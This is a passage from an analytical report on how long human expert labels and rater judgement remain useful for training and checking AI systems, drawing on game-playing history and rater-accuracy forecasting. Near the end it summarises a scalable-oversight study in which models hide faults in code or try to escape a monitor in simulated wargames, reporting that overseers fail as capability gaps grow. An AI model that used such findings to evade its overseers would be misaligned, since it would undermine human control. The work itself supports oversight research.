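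| Translation | Crowd workers | | By 2021 | Fairly strong, with professionals' error marks as the standard |
| Translation | Professional translators and other skilled evaluators | Not in the best systems of 2020 | Possibly by 2025 | Moderate for judgement, because other annotators set the standard; out of date for production |
| Self-contained professional tasks | Experienced professionals | Late 2025 | | Moderate, because it rests on preference and excludes professionals who use AI |
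| Freelance projects | Professionals | Not by November 2026, when the best score was 41.3% | | Moderate, and changing fast |
| Repairs to open-source software | Maintainers | Not in agents up to late 2025 | | Moderate for those agents, weak for current ones |
| Machine-learning research | Authors of the original studies | Not by mid-2026 | | Weak, with two questions and reviewers who knew that an AI had written the papers |
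| Answers to health questions | Physicians | By April 2025 | About level with the average physician in 2025, when applying set criteria | Moderate, with no record of what happened to patients |
| Short literary passages | Lay readers | 2025, with mixed results before extra training | | Moderate, for imitation of known authors |
| Short literary passages | Expert writers | 2025, but only after extra training on each author's books | | Moderate, for imitation of known authors |

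## How long expert examples stayed useful for training game programs

Games fill some of the gaps in that record because the final score shows who played better, without a rater. Researchers have trained game programs on experts' choices since the 1980s, which is long enough to see those choices stop being useful. In backgammon, within about two years, a program trained without them outplayed one trained on them, while the best human players still played better than both. In chess, hand-written human knowledge stayed in a leading program for more than 25 years after a machine beat the world champion.

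### Learning from an expert's choice between two moves

Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, initially trained a neural network to give each backgammon move a score. In 1988 he tried training on comparisons between moves instead, which *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* describes as a better match for how experts think. Few experts can say what a move is worth on an absolute scale, and scoring every bad move would take them far too long. Recording an expert's play is easier. Each recorded move shows that the expert preferred it to all the other legal moves. A typical roll allows about 20 moves, so one choice yields about 19 comparisons.

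Tesauro's network received two positions and learned to predict which one the expert would choose. A network that only compares positions can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Tesauro prevented this by building the network from two matching halves, each of which reduced one position to a single number. The network chose the position with the higher number. Modern reward models have almost the same design.

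The training data came from 400 games in which Tesauro played both sides. In general play, the new network picked his move in 65% of test positions, up from 58% for the old one. It needed only about 300 adjustable weights, instead of 8,000. The new network won 64% of its games against Gammontool, a commercial program, but only 42% against Tesauro, so it was still weaker than its rater.

Tesauro's next program, Neurogammon, also learned from his recorded games. He added inputs, called features, that measured things experts look for, such as the strength of a blockade. Neurogammon played at the level of a strong intermediate player and won the backgammon title at the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

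### Self-play overtakes the expert's labels

Tesauro then built TD-Gammon, which learned by playing against itself. Its network estimated each side's chance of winning and chose the move with the best estimate. If it put White's chances at 60% and then at 70% one move later, training nudged the earlier estimate towards 70%. At the end of the game, the actual result replaced the estimate. The rule for adjusting the network's weights was:

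change in weights = α × (P_next − P_now) × Σ λ^(age) × gradient of each past estimate

P is the estimated chance of winning, α sets the size of each step, and the gradient measures how much each weight affected an estimate. The sum runs over all the estimates so far in the game, and λ controls how much older estimates change. With λ at 0.7, an estimate made three moves earlier counts 0.7³, or 34%, as much as the latest.

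*Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (Tesauro, 1992) compared self-play training with comparison training on more than 15,000 expert-labelled positions. Both kinds of network saw only the raw board. After 200,000 games against itself, the best self-taught network beat the best expert-trained one in 55% of 10,000 games. It also matched Neurogammon, even though Neurogammon used expert features. In the conference version of the paper, Tesauro gave a self-taught network those same features, and it won nearly 60% of its games against Neurogammon.

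Since all four programs also played Gammontool, their results show what the labels and the features were each worth:

| Share of games won against Gammontool | Raw board only | With expert features |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on expert labels | 59.4% | 65% (Neurogammon) |
| Trained by self-play | 66.2% | 73% |

Replacing the labels with self-play added 7 or 8 points, and including the features added 6 or 7. The second column is a rougher comparison, because Neurogammon was a set of specialist networks and the self-taught program was larger and had trained for longer. Tesauro estimated that a human expert would win about 75% against Gammontool. Self-play had therefore become a better way to train a program than the expert's labels before any program played as well as the experts, though experts' ideas about what to look for on the board still helped.

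The labels came from one strong player who was not a champion, and a champion's might have lasted longer. But two of the weaknesses Tesauro found would affect any expert's labels. First, the expert-trained networks copied the player's patient, blocking style, which led them into complicated positions they could not evaluate. The self-taught networks at least learned to handle the positions their own style produced. Second, a fixed set of labels can stop being useful as the model grows, even if every label is right. In simple endgames, where a computer can calculate the best move exactly, small networks did better with about 1,700 expert labels than with self-play. As the networks grew, the expert-trained ones began to fit quirks of those positions and stopped improving, and the self-taught ones caught up.

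It is harder to say when TD-Gammon passed the best humans. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that the program lost about a quarter of a point per game to three leading players in 1991. A later version lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point. Because backgammon involves dice, 40 games are too few to show which of two such evenly matched players is better. In 1998 the program lost a 100-game match to another top player by 8 points, mainly because of one disastrous decision to double the stakes. But an analysis of the individual moves found that the program lost 0.05 points per game through errors, while its opponent lost 0.18. TD-Gammon had probably become better than top humans at moving the checkers some time between 1993 and 1998, although it remained unreliable at doubling.

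### What backgammon experts had got wrong

TD-Gammon also revealed mistakes in what experts believed. For 30 years, nearly all of them had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by moving a checker to a valuable but exposed point, which is called slotting. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis by TD-Gammon that rated separating the two rearmost checkers higher. A few top players tried this and won tournaments with it, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared.

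In a rollout, a computer plays a backgammon position to the end thousands of times with different dice rolls and averages the results. In the final of the 1988 World Cup, the world's highest-rated player made a move that three world-class commentators approved of. A rollout later showed that TD-Gammon's choice, which most experts would have dismissed, was better by almost a tenth of a point.

In both cases, TD-Gammon itself played the rollouts used to compare its choice with the human one, so they were not fully independent evidence. Tesauro gives some reason to trust them, since experts had found that rollouts by much weaker programs were usually reliable. The tournament wins are more independent evidence. By 2006, though, some players had gone back to slotting with a 2-1.

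In 1990, the best available raters would have agreed almost perfectly on how to label these openings, and most of their labels would probably have been wrong. Kit Woolsey, one of the top players of the time, studied dozens of the program's games and concluded that it evaluated positions far better than he did. He still claimed an edge in a few technical positions where a person could calculate the answer, so an expert's verdict may have remained useful there.

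### Human games in AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

Go took much longer. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) trained a network on human games until it predicted the expert's move in 55% of positions, about as often as a strong amateur would. Without looking ahead, the network won 97% of its games against GnuGo, a traditional program.

DeepMind used the same approach in AlphaGo. One network learned to predict human moves, another learned from self-play to predict who would win, and a search procedure used both to look ahead. AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by 4–1 in March 2016. Human examples were still useful at that level. DeepMind had improved a copy of the move-predicting network through self-play, and the copy easily beat the original. Yet the original guided the search better, probably because human players' choices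 covered a wider range of promising moves.

In October 2017 DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games. Before each move, the program searched ahead from its network's first guesses and usually found a better move. Training then adjusted the network to match the moves the search had chosen and to predict the winner, which made the next round of searching stronger. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* reports that after 36 hours of training, the program overtook the version that had beaten Lee. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0.

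That score is weak evidence of the value of human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. When the researchers trained different network designs on identical games, each of the two main changes to the network added about 600 Elo points. In a fairer test, they trained one copy of the new network on human games from an online server and another by self-play. The self-taught copy was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours.

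| | Trained on human games | Self-taught for 3 days | Larger network, self-taught for 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals' moves predicted | 54.3% | 49.0% | 51.3% |
| Error in predicting who won professionals' games (lower is better) | 0.207 | 0.177 | 0.180 |

The human-trained network predicted professionals' moves better but played worse. Tesauro had found the same in backgammon, where the expert-trained networks agreed with him more often on test positions but lost more games. He suspected that they scored higher on the test because they had picked up his arbitrary habits. In both games, choosing the kind of network that agreed more with experts would have meant choosing the weaker player. Lower agreement did not always mean stronger play, though, since the 40-day network was stronger than the 3-day one and agreed with professionals slightly more.

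The self-taught networks were also better at predicting which professional would win, according to the table in the paper, although a sentence in the text says the opposite. This comes close to a test of judgement, but not a fair one, because the researchers put very little weight on predicting winners when they trained the other network on human games.

Silver and colleagues suggest that expert data may limit the performance of systems trained to copy it. Some chess models have outplayed the people whose games they learned from, so this limit is looser than it sounds, even for copying. Human data did not hold AlphaGo Master to human strength. The program started from human games, then learned by self-play, and beat top professionals 60–0 in January 2017. AlphaGo Zero later beat Master 89–11, but Master also kept some hand-made features and an older way of evaluating positions, so it is unclear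 how much of its defeat was due to starting from human games.

### Hand-written knowledge in chess and shogi

Chess programs depended on experts in a different way. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½–2½ in May 1997. Its evaluation function, the formula that scores a position, had thousands of features, which its programmers designed with advice from grandmasters. They set most of the weights by hand. A very fast search made up for much of what the formula missed.

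In shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, Kunihito Hoki's program Bonanza learned its weights from professional games. Training adjusted the weights until a search from the professional's move tended to score higher than a search from the alternatives. Bonanza used this method, which was comparison training with a search added, to win the world computer championship in 2006. Other developers copied it, and their programs beat professional players in public matches in 2013. In May 2017 the program Ponanza completed a 2–0 win over the holder of the Meijin title, one of the two most prestigious in shogi. By then its developers were training it on the results of its own searches instead of professional games.

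In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which learned chess and shogi from their rules alone and beat the leading programs in both. The volunteers who developed Stockfish, the chess program it beat, kept their hand-written evaluation for years afterwards. They tested changes by having versions of the program play each other, so they no longer used experts' choices as examples. The remaining human contribution was mostly the choice of features, as in TD-Gammon.

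Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, added a small neural network of a type invented for shogi. The network was trained on positions that Stockfish had scored by searching with its hand-written evaluation, so the human knowledge in that evaluation helped train the network that largely replaced it. Later networks learned largely from the games of Leela Chess Zero, a self-taught program modelled on AlphaZero. Stockfish still used the hand-written evaluation for some lopsided positions until version 16.1 removed it in February 2024.

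### How long the lags were

The first column of dates is for the strongest programs that still relied on expert examples or, in chess, hand-written expert knowledge. These are the dates of matches, releases and publications, so the work behind them was often finished some months earlier.

| Game | Human-trained peak | Best humans passed | Human data dropped | Time from peak to dropping | Time from passing humans to dropping |
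|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 1989 (Neurogammon) | Between 1993 and 1998 (TD-Gammon) | 1991, for labels but not features | 2 years | Dropped 2 to 7 years earlier |
| Go | January 2017 (AlphaGo Master) | March 2016 (AlphaGo) | October 2017 (AlphaGo Zero) | 9 months | 19 months |
| Shogi | About 2013 (programs using Bonanza's method) | May 2017 (Ponanza) | By December 2017 (AlphaZero) | About 4 years | 7 months at most |
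| Chess | January 2020 (Stockfish 11) | May 1997 (Deep Blue) | December 2017 (AlphaZero); February 2024 (Stockfish) | 4 years within Stockfish | 20½ years; nearly 27 for Stockfish |

The chess row is not strictly comparable with the others because it covers human-designed features, not labels. If TD-Gammon's features counted too, human data in backgammon would also have stayed useful years longer than the labels did. Some of the other dates are also debatable. Deep Blue won its six-game match by one point, and a stricter standard would put the crossover in chess in the mid-2000s, which would still leave a lag of more than ten years.

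Developers could eventually drop human examples in all four games because each game's result is a perfect score signal. All four games have this advantage, so it does not explain why the lags were so different.

The difficulty of making self-play work explains more. In backgammon, the dice lead even a weak program into new positions, and a good evaluation lets a program choose strong moves with hardly any looking ahead. The self-taught network that matched Neurogammon needed two weeks on one workstation. Researchers also tried self-play in Go during the 1990s, but NeuroGo, a 1996 program, reached only a weak amateur level. Success in Go took about 20 more years because it required better networks, a way to build search into training, and enough computing power.

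TD-Gammon scored roughly 220 million positions in training, based on 200,000 games with about 55 moves each and 20 options per move. AlphaGo Zero's first run played about 5 million games and simulated 1,600 continuations before each move. If its games averaged 200 moves, it ran about 1.6 trillion simulations. That is about 7,000 times the number of positions TD-Gammon scored, and each simulation used a far larger network.

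Human knowledge stayed useful in chess partly because a hand-written formula for scoring positions runs quickly, which lets the program search many more of them. Ordinary neural networks were too slow to compete on a home computer. In 2020, Stockfish adopted a network design that recalculates only the parts affected by the last move, which removed most of the formula's speed advantage. People also continued to improve the engines' play for some years after 1997 by choosing between their suggestions.

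The date when programs passed the best humans was therefore a poor guide to when human data stopped being useful. Expert labels in backgammon stopped being useful before that date, while human knowledge in chess stayed useful long after it. The timing depended more on when developers found another source of judgement that was accurate and practical to use millions of times. Language model developers already have something like this for code that comes with good tests, so expert labels on that kind of code could stop being useful as quickly as Tesauro's did. Developers have no equivalent of a rollout for a letter of condolence or a treatment plan, so the lags in the table can't be used to estimate how long expert labels will stay useful for those tasks.

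## How long human judgement added something to chess and Go engines

For about a decade after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people working with chess engines probably still played better than engines alone. By the mid-2010s the human contribution was hard to detect in games lasting a few hours, and by 2023 it had almost disappeared even in games where players could think about a move for days.

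*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, points out that showing people added something requires a comparison with engines playing alone.

### Freestyle tournaments, 2005 to 2008

Freestyle chess lets entrants use any help they like. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight online freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008, and let engines enter alone in the first six. It also owned Hydra, a chess machine that many expected to win the first tournament. According to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005), a 16-processor Hydra playing alone scored 3.5 out of 8 in the main stage. A 32-processor version with some human help scored 4. An unknown entry called ZackS came first with 6.5.

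ZackS turned out to be two American amateurs with three ordinary computers and four commercial engines. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that they beat a grandmaster's team 2.5–1.5 in the final. *Effective Generative AI* (2024) quotes Kasparov's later conclusion that a weak player with a machine and a good way of working was better than a strong computer alone.

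About 25 games are weak evidence for that conclusion. One of the amateurs told ChessBase that they had been very lucky in the first two rounds, and two years later ZackS came 54th out of 112.

Engines playing alone also had successes. *Freestyle tournament*, a report by the correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel, says that the engine Rybka, running on a single ordinary PC, clearly won the main stage of the second event in 2006. In the main stage of June 2007, about half the entrants let their engines play unattended, and these engines took five of the ten places in the final. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that one of them, a copy of Rybka running on 32 processors, finished first. Human help thus gave entrants no obvious advantage at that stage.

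The same machine came sixth in the final. Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* reports that a team led by Rybka's author won. The machine had surprised its opponents in the main stage, but the finalists knew whom they would face and could prepare for it. The organisers then barred unattended engines, partly because of technical problems, so the last two tournaments offered no comparison between engines playing alone and humans working with engines.

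### Comparing the moves

In *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014) got more information from a small number of games by assessing every move. They used a later version of Rybka to analyse three freestyle finals from 2007–08 and 84 games that leading engines played without human help in the same period. They then converted the quality of the moves into ratings on the Elo scale.

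| | All moves | First 60 moves of each game |
|---|---|---|
| Engines alone, 2007–08 | 2985 | 3056 |
| Human-engine teams, 2007–08 | 3106 | 3112 |
| Engines alone, 2013 | 3083 | 3096 |

A lead of 121 points corresponds to an expected score of 67%. But the engines had played many more long endings, and without those the lead falls to 56 points, an expected score of 58%. This smaller lead is still about 2.6 standard errors above zero, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

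Computing power is a likelier explanation for the teams' advantage. Each engine playing alone used one processor core, while a good freestyle computer of the time had four and some teams ran several computers. The engines had more thinking time, which would have partly offset this. Using Rybka to assess the moves may also have favoured the teams, since many of them had used it. In an earlier analysis, *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Regan used Stockfish instead. Teams produced half of the performances in that comparison. They took 85 of the top 100 places for matching Stockfish's moves, but slightly less than half of the top places for keeping errors small.

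The people in human-engine teams were at least making real choices. Regan and colleagues found that these teams, like human players, steered games into positions with few reasonable moves more than engines playing alone did.

By 2013, engines alone played about as well as teams of humans and engines had in 2007–08. This does not show that people had stopped adding anything, because a team in 2013 would have had the 2013 engines too.

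### The 2014 tournament

A better test came the next year, when 30 entrants could choose before each round whether to play as a team or leave the game to an engine. After 18 of the 29 rounds, the teams had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13 of their 96 games against engines playing alone, a score of 55.7% (Nickel 2014, *The Freestyle Battle 2014*).

The teams had the advantage of playing White in 54 of those games. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black, and weighting the two colours equally lowers their score to 54.4%. That is about 1.5 standard errors above an even score, so the people may have added nothing. Against a private engine running on unusually powerful computers, the teams won four games, lost four and drew 22.

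In 2017 an engine playing alone won another large freestyle tournament, and the best human-engine team came third.

### What people could still do

Twenty of the teams' 24 wins in 2014 came with White, which Nickel took as a sign that their advantage lay mainly in the opening. The teams could prepare openings that led to positions engines handled badly, or that exploited a particular opponent's known weakness. They could also run several engines and investigate their disagreements. *Playing Chess With the Devil*, an account of a discussion with freestyle experts, says that weak players could help strong ones partly by choosing between programs that disagreed.

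Humans also decided what the engine should spend its time on. In one 2014 game, Black could have won with a queen check followed by a rook sacrifice whose benefit appeared only about ten moves later. Several engines rated the position as roughly even, and the player with Black trusted them and traded into an equal ending. The tournament gave each side 90 minutes plus 15 seconds a move. In later tests, Stockfish took three minutes to find the check, and Houdini, another leading engine, took 80 minutes. When someone entered the first few moves by hand, Stockfish found the sacrifice in about half a minute.

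People also introduced errors. Molina (2014), in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, lists three games from the same tournament in which a mouse slip or a wrongly entered move turned a draw into a loss.

A much weaker partner can still help a stronger one. Shoresh (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, simulated human-AI teams by pairing Maia, a chess program that imitates human players, with the far stronger Leela. The pairs had a high potential to play better than either program alone, but to do so a team has to recognise the positions in which the weaker partner is right. The same difficulty kept people from improving on AI models in the complementarity studies.

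### Correspondence chess

Human judgement stayed useful for longer in correspondence chess, where players may take days over a move and the international federation allows engines. Jon Edwards, who won the world championship that ended in 2022, describes how human judgement came to matter less in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). In one of his earlier games, engines recommended a line that won a pawn but led to an ending in which the opponent could block every attempt to make progress. Edwards saw this, found a different move and won.

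Edwards writes that engines with neural networks changed this within about two years. He won the championship with two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. He thought people might still outplan engines when the pawns were locked in place, and tested the idea in one game of the final, which ended in a draw after 119 moves.

Other evidence comes from players' posts on a computer chess forum. In *correspondence chess in the age of NNUE* (2021), a highly rated player who had won about a quarter of more than 500 games reported only two wins since 2017, one of them again due to a clerical error. The player also mentions a grandmaster who had recently won with moves the engines did not select. In *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, Uski (2023) reports that the first 55 games to finish in the next world championship final were all draws. Nine wins appeared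 in the table after one of the players died.

These draws are weaker evidence than they look. If good play by both sides always leads to a draw, someone who improves on the engine's moves gets the same result as someone who copies them. Human skill may therefore have still mattered after the results stopped reflecting it. Correspondence events also have no official engine-only entrants to compare with. The federation has since started an experiment that could provide better evidence. Games start from unbalanced openings, so far fewer should end in draws, as players describe in Uski's *ICCF tries to value draws* (2025).

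### When people stopped adding value

In chess games lasting a few hours, people probably stopped improving on engines' play between 2008 and 2017, 11 to 20 years after Kasparov's 1997 defeat. The earlier date is based on analysis of moves, and the later one on two tournaments. In correspondence chess, they probably stopped between 2017 and 2023, 20 to 26 years after the defeat, but that range is based mostly on players' own accounts. Extra thinking time seems to have kept people useful for longer, but the evidence is too weak to show how much longer.

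In comments that appear in *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), the writer Gwern Branwen estimated that human judgement added something to engines for barely a decade in chess and at most a year in Go. The chess figure is low partly because human-engine matches began only in 1998. Branwen had no tournaments between human-engine teams and programs to use as evidence for Go, so that figure is a guess based on how quickly AlphaGo improved.

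### A blind spot in Go

Later events in Go make it harder to name a single date when human judgement stopped adding something. Years after programs had passed the best professionals, researchers trained another program to look for weaknesses in a leading one. This revealed that the leading program misjudged certain large groups of stones arranged in a ring. Amateurs who learned to exploit this could beat the program, which no professional could do by playing normally.

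A rating measures a program's average strength against ordinary opponents and is a poor guide to its worst case. Suppose a program loses one ordinary game in 1,000 because of a blind spot. A supervisor who caught every such case would raise its score by only 0.1 percentage points, far too little to detect in a test of a few hundred games. The same supervisor could save most of the games against an opponent who aimed for the blind spot every time.

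A developer whose raters no longer improve average accuracy may therefore still need people to watch for known failures, especially where users have a reason to trigger them. But in Go, another program found the engine's weakness, and people learned to exploit it afterwards. Supervisors relying on their own judgement of the engine's play would probably have missed it.

### Judging advice from stronger players

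A series of informal games called *Deception Chess* tested whether weak players can use advice they could not have produced themselves. A weak player faced a stronger computer opponent with help from three advisers who were better than both. One adviser was honest and the other two wanted the player to lose, but the player did not know which was which. This setup resembles debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge.

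A majority vote would fail because the two dishonest advisers can outvote the honest one. Judging advisers by their record is also risky, since a dishonest one can give sound advice for 30 moves and then recommend a losing move. The player has to follow the arguments well enough to see which adviser is right when it matters.

There were too few games to estimate how often players manage this. Some of the difficulty was also unrelated to deception, since the player in the second game was new to chess and the helpers had to explain how to read the notation for moves. The advisers were human, so the games provide little evidence about advice from a system as far above its user as a modern engine is above a beginner.

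### Finding errors without knowing the right answer

People can also check an engine without judging its advice. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for answers that contradict one another, and found that a chess engine sometimes gave opposite evaluations to two boards that were equivalent under the rules.

Suppose an engine gives White a 70% chance of winning in one position and 40% in an equivalent one. The true chance must be the same in both, so at least one estimate is wrong by 15 points or more. Someone who barely plays chess can work this out without knowing which estimate is worse or what the best move is.

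The method also works where nobody has the answers. Fluri and colleagues found GPT-4 forecasting that sports records would get better and then worse, which is impossible. In another test, an AI judge granted bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's record. Singh and colleagues similarly checked AI judges by requiring the same verdict in both orders of presentation.

Consistency checks can prove that a model has made a mistake, but a model can pass them and still be wrong. For example, an engine will pass if it misjudges a position and its mirror image in the same way. The checks are still a good use for raters whom a model has overtaken, because it takes much less skill to know that a worse criminal record should not help a defendant than to decide who should get bail.

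### Players who learned from the programs

The comparisons so far treat human ability as fixed, but people can learn from the systems that beat them. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis of 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chances of winning. The quality of professionals' decisions had changed little for decades, but it rose after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also made novel moves more often, and their novel moves were better than before.

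Some of the improvement may come from memorised opening sequences, which would help less in unfamiliar positions. The study also cannot fully separate the programs' influence from other changes in professional Go over the same years. But the sudden rise after a long plateau makes it likely that the programs were the main cause.

Lisa Schut and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, tried teaching people AlphaZero's ideas directly. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for ideas that did not appear in human games, and kept those that another program could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the ideas, studied AlphaZero's answers, and then attempted new positions. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often on the new positions. Four players are too few to estimate the typical benefit, and some may have improved through practice with that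 kind of puzzle.

Training raters on a stronger model's work could therefore keep them useful for longer, though the model may improve faster than they do. This training could also make them less useful as an independent check. Both studies measured progress by a program's standards, and a player who learns to evaluate positions as a program does may also learn its blind spots. A developer that trains raters this way should test whether they catch the model's known mistakes, as well as how often they agree with it.

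## Estimating how much time is left

A developer has to decide in advance how many months of labels to buy, whereas chess players could see only in hindsight when they had stopped improving on engines' moves. That decision depends on the raters' shelf life, the time until their accuracy on the current model's outputs falls below a chosen threshold. A developer can estimate it from the trend in its raters' accuracy, how fast models are improving, and how long human judgement stayed useful in other cases.

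### Choosing the threshold

A sensible threshold is the accuracy at which another source of labels becomes better value. When errors are random, the number of training labels needed grows in proportion to 1/(2p − 1)². Raters with accuracy p who charge c per label are therefore as good a buy as experts with accuracy q who charge C when:

2p − 1 = (2q − 1) × √(c / C)

Suppose the bicycle company pays its raters $4 a label and could hire experts, who are right 80% of the time, for $36 a label. The right-hand side is 0.6 × 1/3, or 0.2, so the threshold is 60%. If the experts charged $16, the threshold would be 65%.

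The calculation changes when the company acts on each verdict, for instance to choose which brake-repair instructions to publish. If a wrong choice costs L, the threshold is:

p = q − (C − c) / L

With a loss of $160 per mistake, the threshold is again 60%. With a loss of $640, it is 75%. Raters who are 75% accurate today could therefore still be worth paying for training data, even though they are already at the threshold for checking published instructions.

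Both formulas leave out biases that raters share. If raters are right less than half the time on some kind of pair, their preferences on those pairs are already no longer useful, however accurate the raters are on average.

### Extending the trend in rater accuracy

The simplest forecast extends a line through repeated measurements. Percentages are awkward for this, because a straight line eventually passes 0% or 100%. Statisticians often use the logit instead:

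logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the logit of p is the difference in reward that would produce an accuracy of p. If the logit falls steadily, the difference raters can perceive therefore shrinks by the same amount each month.

Suppose the company's raters are 75% accurate now, the threshold is 60%, and the logit is falling by 0.1 a month. The logit of 75% is 1.10 and the logit of 60% is 0.41, so:

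months left = (1.10 − 0.41) / 0.1 ≈ 7

The answer is very sensitive to the slope:

| Monthly fall in logit | Threshold 65% | Threshold 60% | Threshold 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.6 months | 13.9 months | 18.0 months |
| 0.1 | 4.8 months | 6.9 months | 9.0 months |
| 0.2 | 2.4 months | 3.5 months | 4.5 months |

The slope is also hard to measure well. Suppose the company has tested its raters on 400 fresh pairs a month for six months. The standard error of each month's logit is 1/√(n × p × (1 − p)), or about 0.12, so chance alone can easily shift a result by more than a month's decline. A line through all six results gives a slope of 0.1, plus or minus about 0.06. Allowing for the uncertainty in current accuracy as well, the 95% range for the time left is about 3 to 20 months. The upper end is high because a shallow line takes a long time to reach the threshold.

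With only three monthly tests, the company could not tell whether its raters' accuracy was falling. Testing 1,600 pairs a month for six months would narrow the range to roughly 5 to 11 months. A year of monthly 400-pair tests would do about as well with half as many pairs in total, provided the decline had been steady all year.

These ranges leave out the error from the choice of curve. When accuracy is 75%, a monthly fall of 0.1 in the logit lowers it by about 1.9 percentage points. If the raters kept losing 1.9 points a month, they would reach 60% after 8 months instead of 7. If they increasingly had to guess, their accuracy would level off towards 50%, and with the same initial rate of decline it would reach 60% after about 12 months. The logit line fits better when a model is learning to exploit its raters' weaknesses, because accuracy can then fall below 50%, as it did for some of the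 readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

A developer can compare curves by fitting them to its earlier results and checking which best predicts the latest ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve this way on AI progress, judging them mainly on predictions up to six months ahead. On three of its four measures of capability, a pair of straight lines predicted best, with a steeper line for models that reason at length before answering than for those that don't. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, even though the comparison used years of data on many models. Six monthly tests of raters are far too few to show which curve is right, so a developer should report estimates from more than one.

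Accuracy may also fall in steps, since the outputs change only when the company updates its model. If it releases a version every three months and each lowers the logit by 0.3, the raters will be about 62% accurate after two releases and 55% after three. Their accuracy would never be exactly 60%, so the company would have to decide whether to use them for the third release.

### Using the gap in capability

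A developer cannot tell from a trend in rater accuracy that its next model will improve faster than the last few did. To anticipate this, the developer needs to know how accuracy depends on the difference in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured this relationship using language models in both roles.

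The researchers had 14 models play games in which an overseer tries to catch or correctly judge an opponent. Each model received one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, and the difference between the two sides' ratings gives the overseer's chance of success, as in chess. The researchers then compared these game ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by its Chatbot Arena rating. They proposed that a model's game rating is flat while the model is too weak to play the game, rises in a straight line as general ability increases, and flattens again once the model plays as well as the game allows. All three parts of this curve appeared in a simple counting game. In the four oversight games, the steepness of each side's rising line mattered most.

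| Game | Overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers find the secret killer among them | Helps both sides, overseers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Helps judges but not debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots a hidden fault in a program | Helps both sides, opponents more | 10.0% |
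| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Helps monitors, with little effect on opponents | 9.4% |

For a developer with human raters, the success rates are less alarming than they look, but also less reliable. They describe a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best result, but every step has to succeed, and three steps with an 80% chance each would all succeed only 51% of the time. Debate's 51.7% is also barely better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. The strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 Arena points apart, so every success rate at 400 points is an extrapolation.

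The slopes are more useful. In Debate, stronger debaters were no harder to judge. If that holds, a judge's accuracy need not decline as models improve, but the result comes from 20 questions in each of four sets, and judges in one set gained little from greater ability. In Backdoor Code, stronger opponents won more often because more of their hidden faults worked, and the working ones were no harder to detect. A developer's raters could similarly do worse because a model has become more competent, even if it is no more deceptive.

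Applied to the bicycle company, the Elo formula turns accuracy into rating points. An accuracy of 75% corresponds to a lead of 191 points, and 60% to a lead of 70. The raters can therefore lose about 120 points before they reach the threshold, and the time this takes is:

months left = 120 / (slope × monthly growth in the model's general rating)

The slope here is how many points harder the task becomes for raters when the model's general rating rises by one point. This assumes that the raters' ability stays the same and that judging two outputs works like one of these games, which nobody has tested with people.

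### How fast models are improving

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best models have gained 14 points a year on it since September 2024, while the best models that did not reason at length had been gaining 6 points a year. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in September 2026, almost exactly on the trend.

This scale differs from the Arena scale that Engels and colleagues used, but ten of their models also have ECI scores. In a straight-line fit to those ten, one ECI point equals about 9 Arena points, so 14 ECI points a year would be roughly 130 Arena points a year, or 11 a month. With a slope of 1, the company's raters would reach the threshold in 120 / 11, or about 11 months. With a slope of 2, they would reach it in 5 or 6 months, and with a slope of 0, as for the debaters, they would never reach it.

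The conversion is crude because all ten models date from early 2025 or before and are much weaker than current ones. Arena ratings also come from users' votes, so they may stop tracking ability once users cannot tell which answer is better, which is the same problem the developer is trying to predict.

A developer can avoid the Arena scale by measuring how much rater accuracy falls for each ECI point its own model gains. Suppose the bicycle company's model has kept pace with the ECI trend of 14 points a year while the logit fell by 0.1 a month. The logit has then fallen by about 0.086 per ECI point, and rater accuracy will reach 60% after about 8 more points. At the trend rate, that takes 7 months, the same as before. But if the company expects its next model to gain 8 points, the raters may reach the threshold as soon as that model is ready.

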